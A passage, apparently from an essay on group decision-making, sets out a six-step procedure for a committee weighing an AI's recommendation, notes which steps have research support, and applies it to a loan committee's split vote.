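| 1. Members read the file without the AI's output. Each privately sends the secretary an estimate, a reason and a prediction of how many members would approve. | Judging first: yes, mostly with people working alone. Predicting colleagues' answers: no. |
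| 2. The secretary releases the AI's output, and each member privately sends a revised estimate. | Yes, with people working alone. |
| 3. Before anyone speaks, the secretary shows the committee all the estimates, predictions and reasons without names. | Only in a different form, in which an AI rewrote members' private opinions or objections. |
| 4. Members discuss the evidence in random order and go round the table at least twice. | No. Imbert and colleagues simulated this without AI. |
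| 5. Members vote by secret ballot, and the minutes record the totals and the reasons on each side. | No. |
| 6. If the vote contradicts the AI, someone who has seen neither result judges the case alone, and the committee considers that opinion before making its decision final. | Partly. Berger and colleagues simulated a similar step using individuals' answers. |

On the loan committee, the first two steps would each show two members in favour and three against, so the secretary could see that the AI had changed nobody's mind. The third step would show the same split beside predictions of 80% support. The doubters might still worry about how the chair would react, but each would know before the discussion that two colleagues also opposed the loan.
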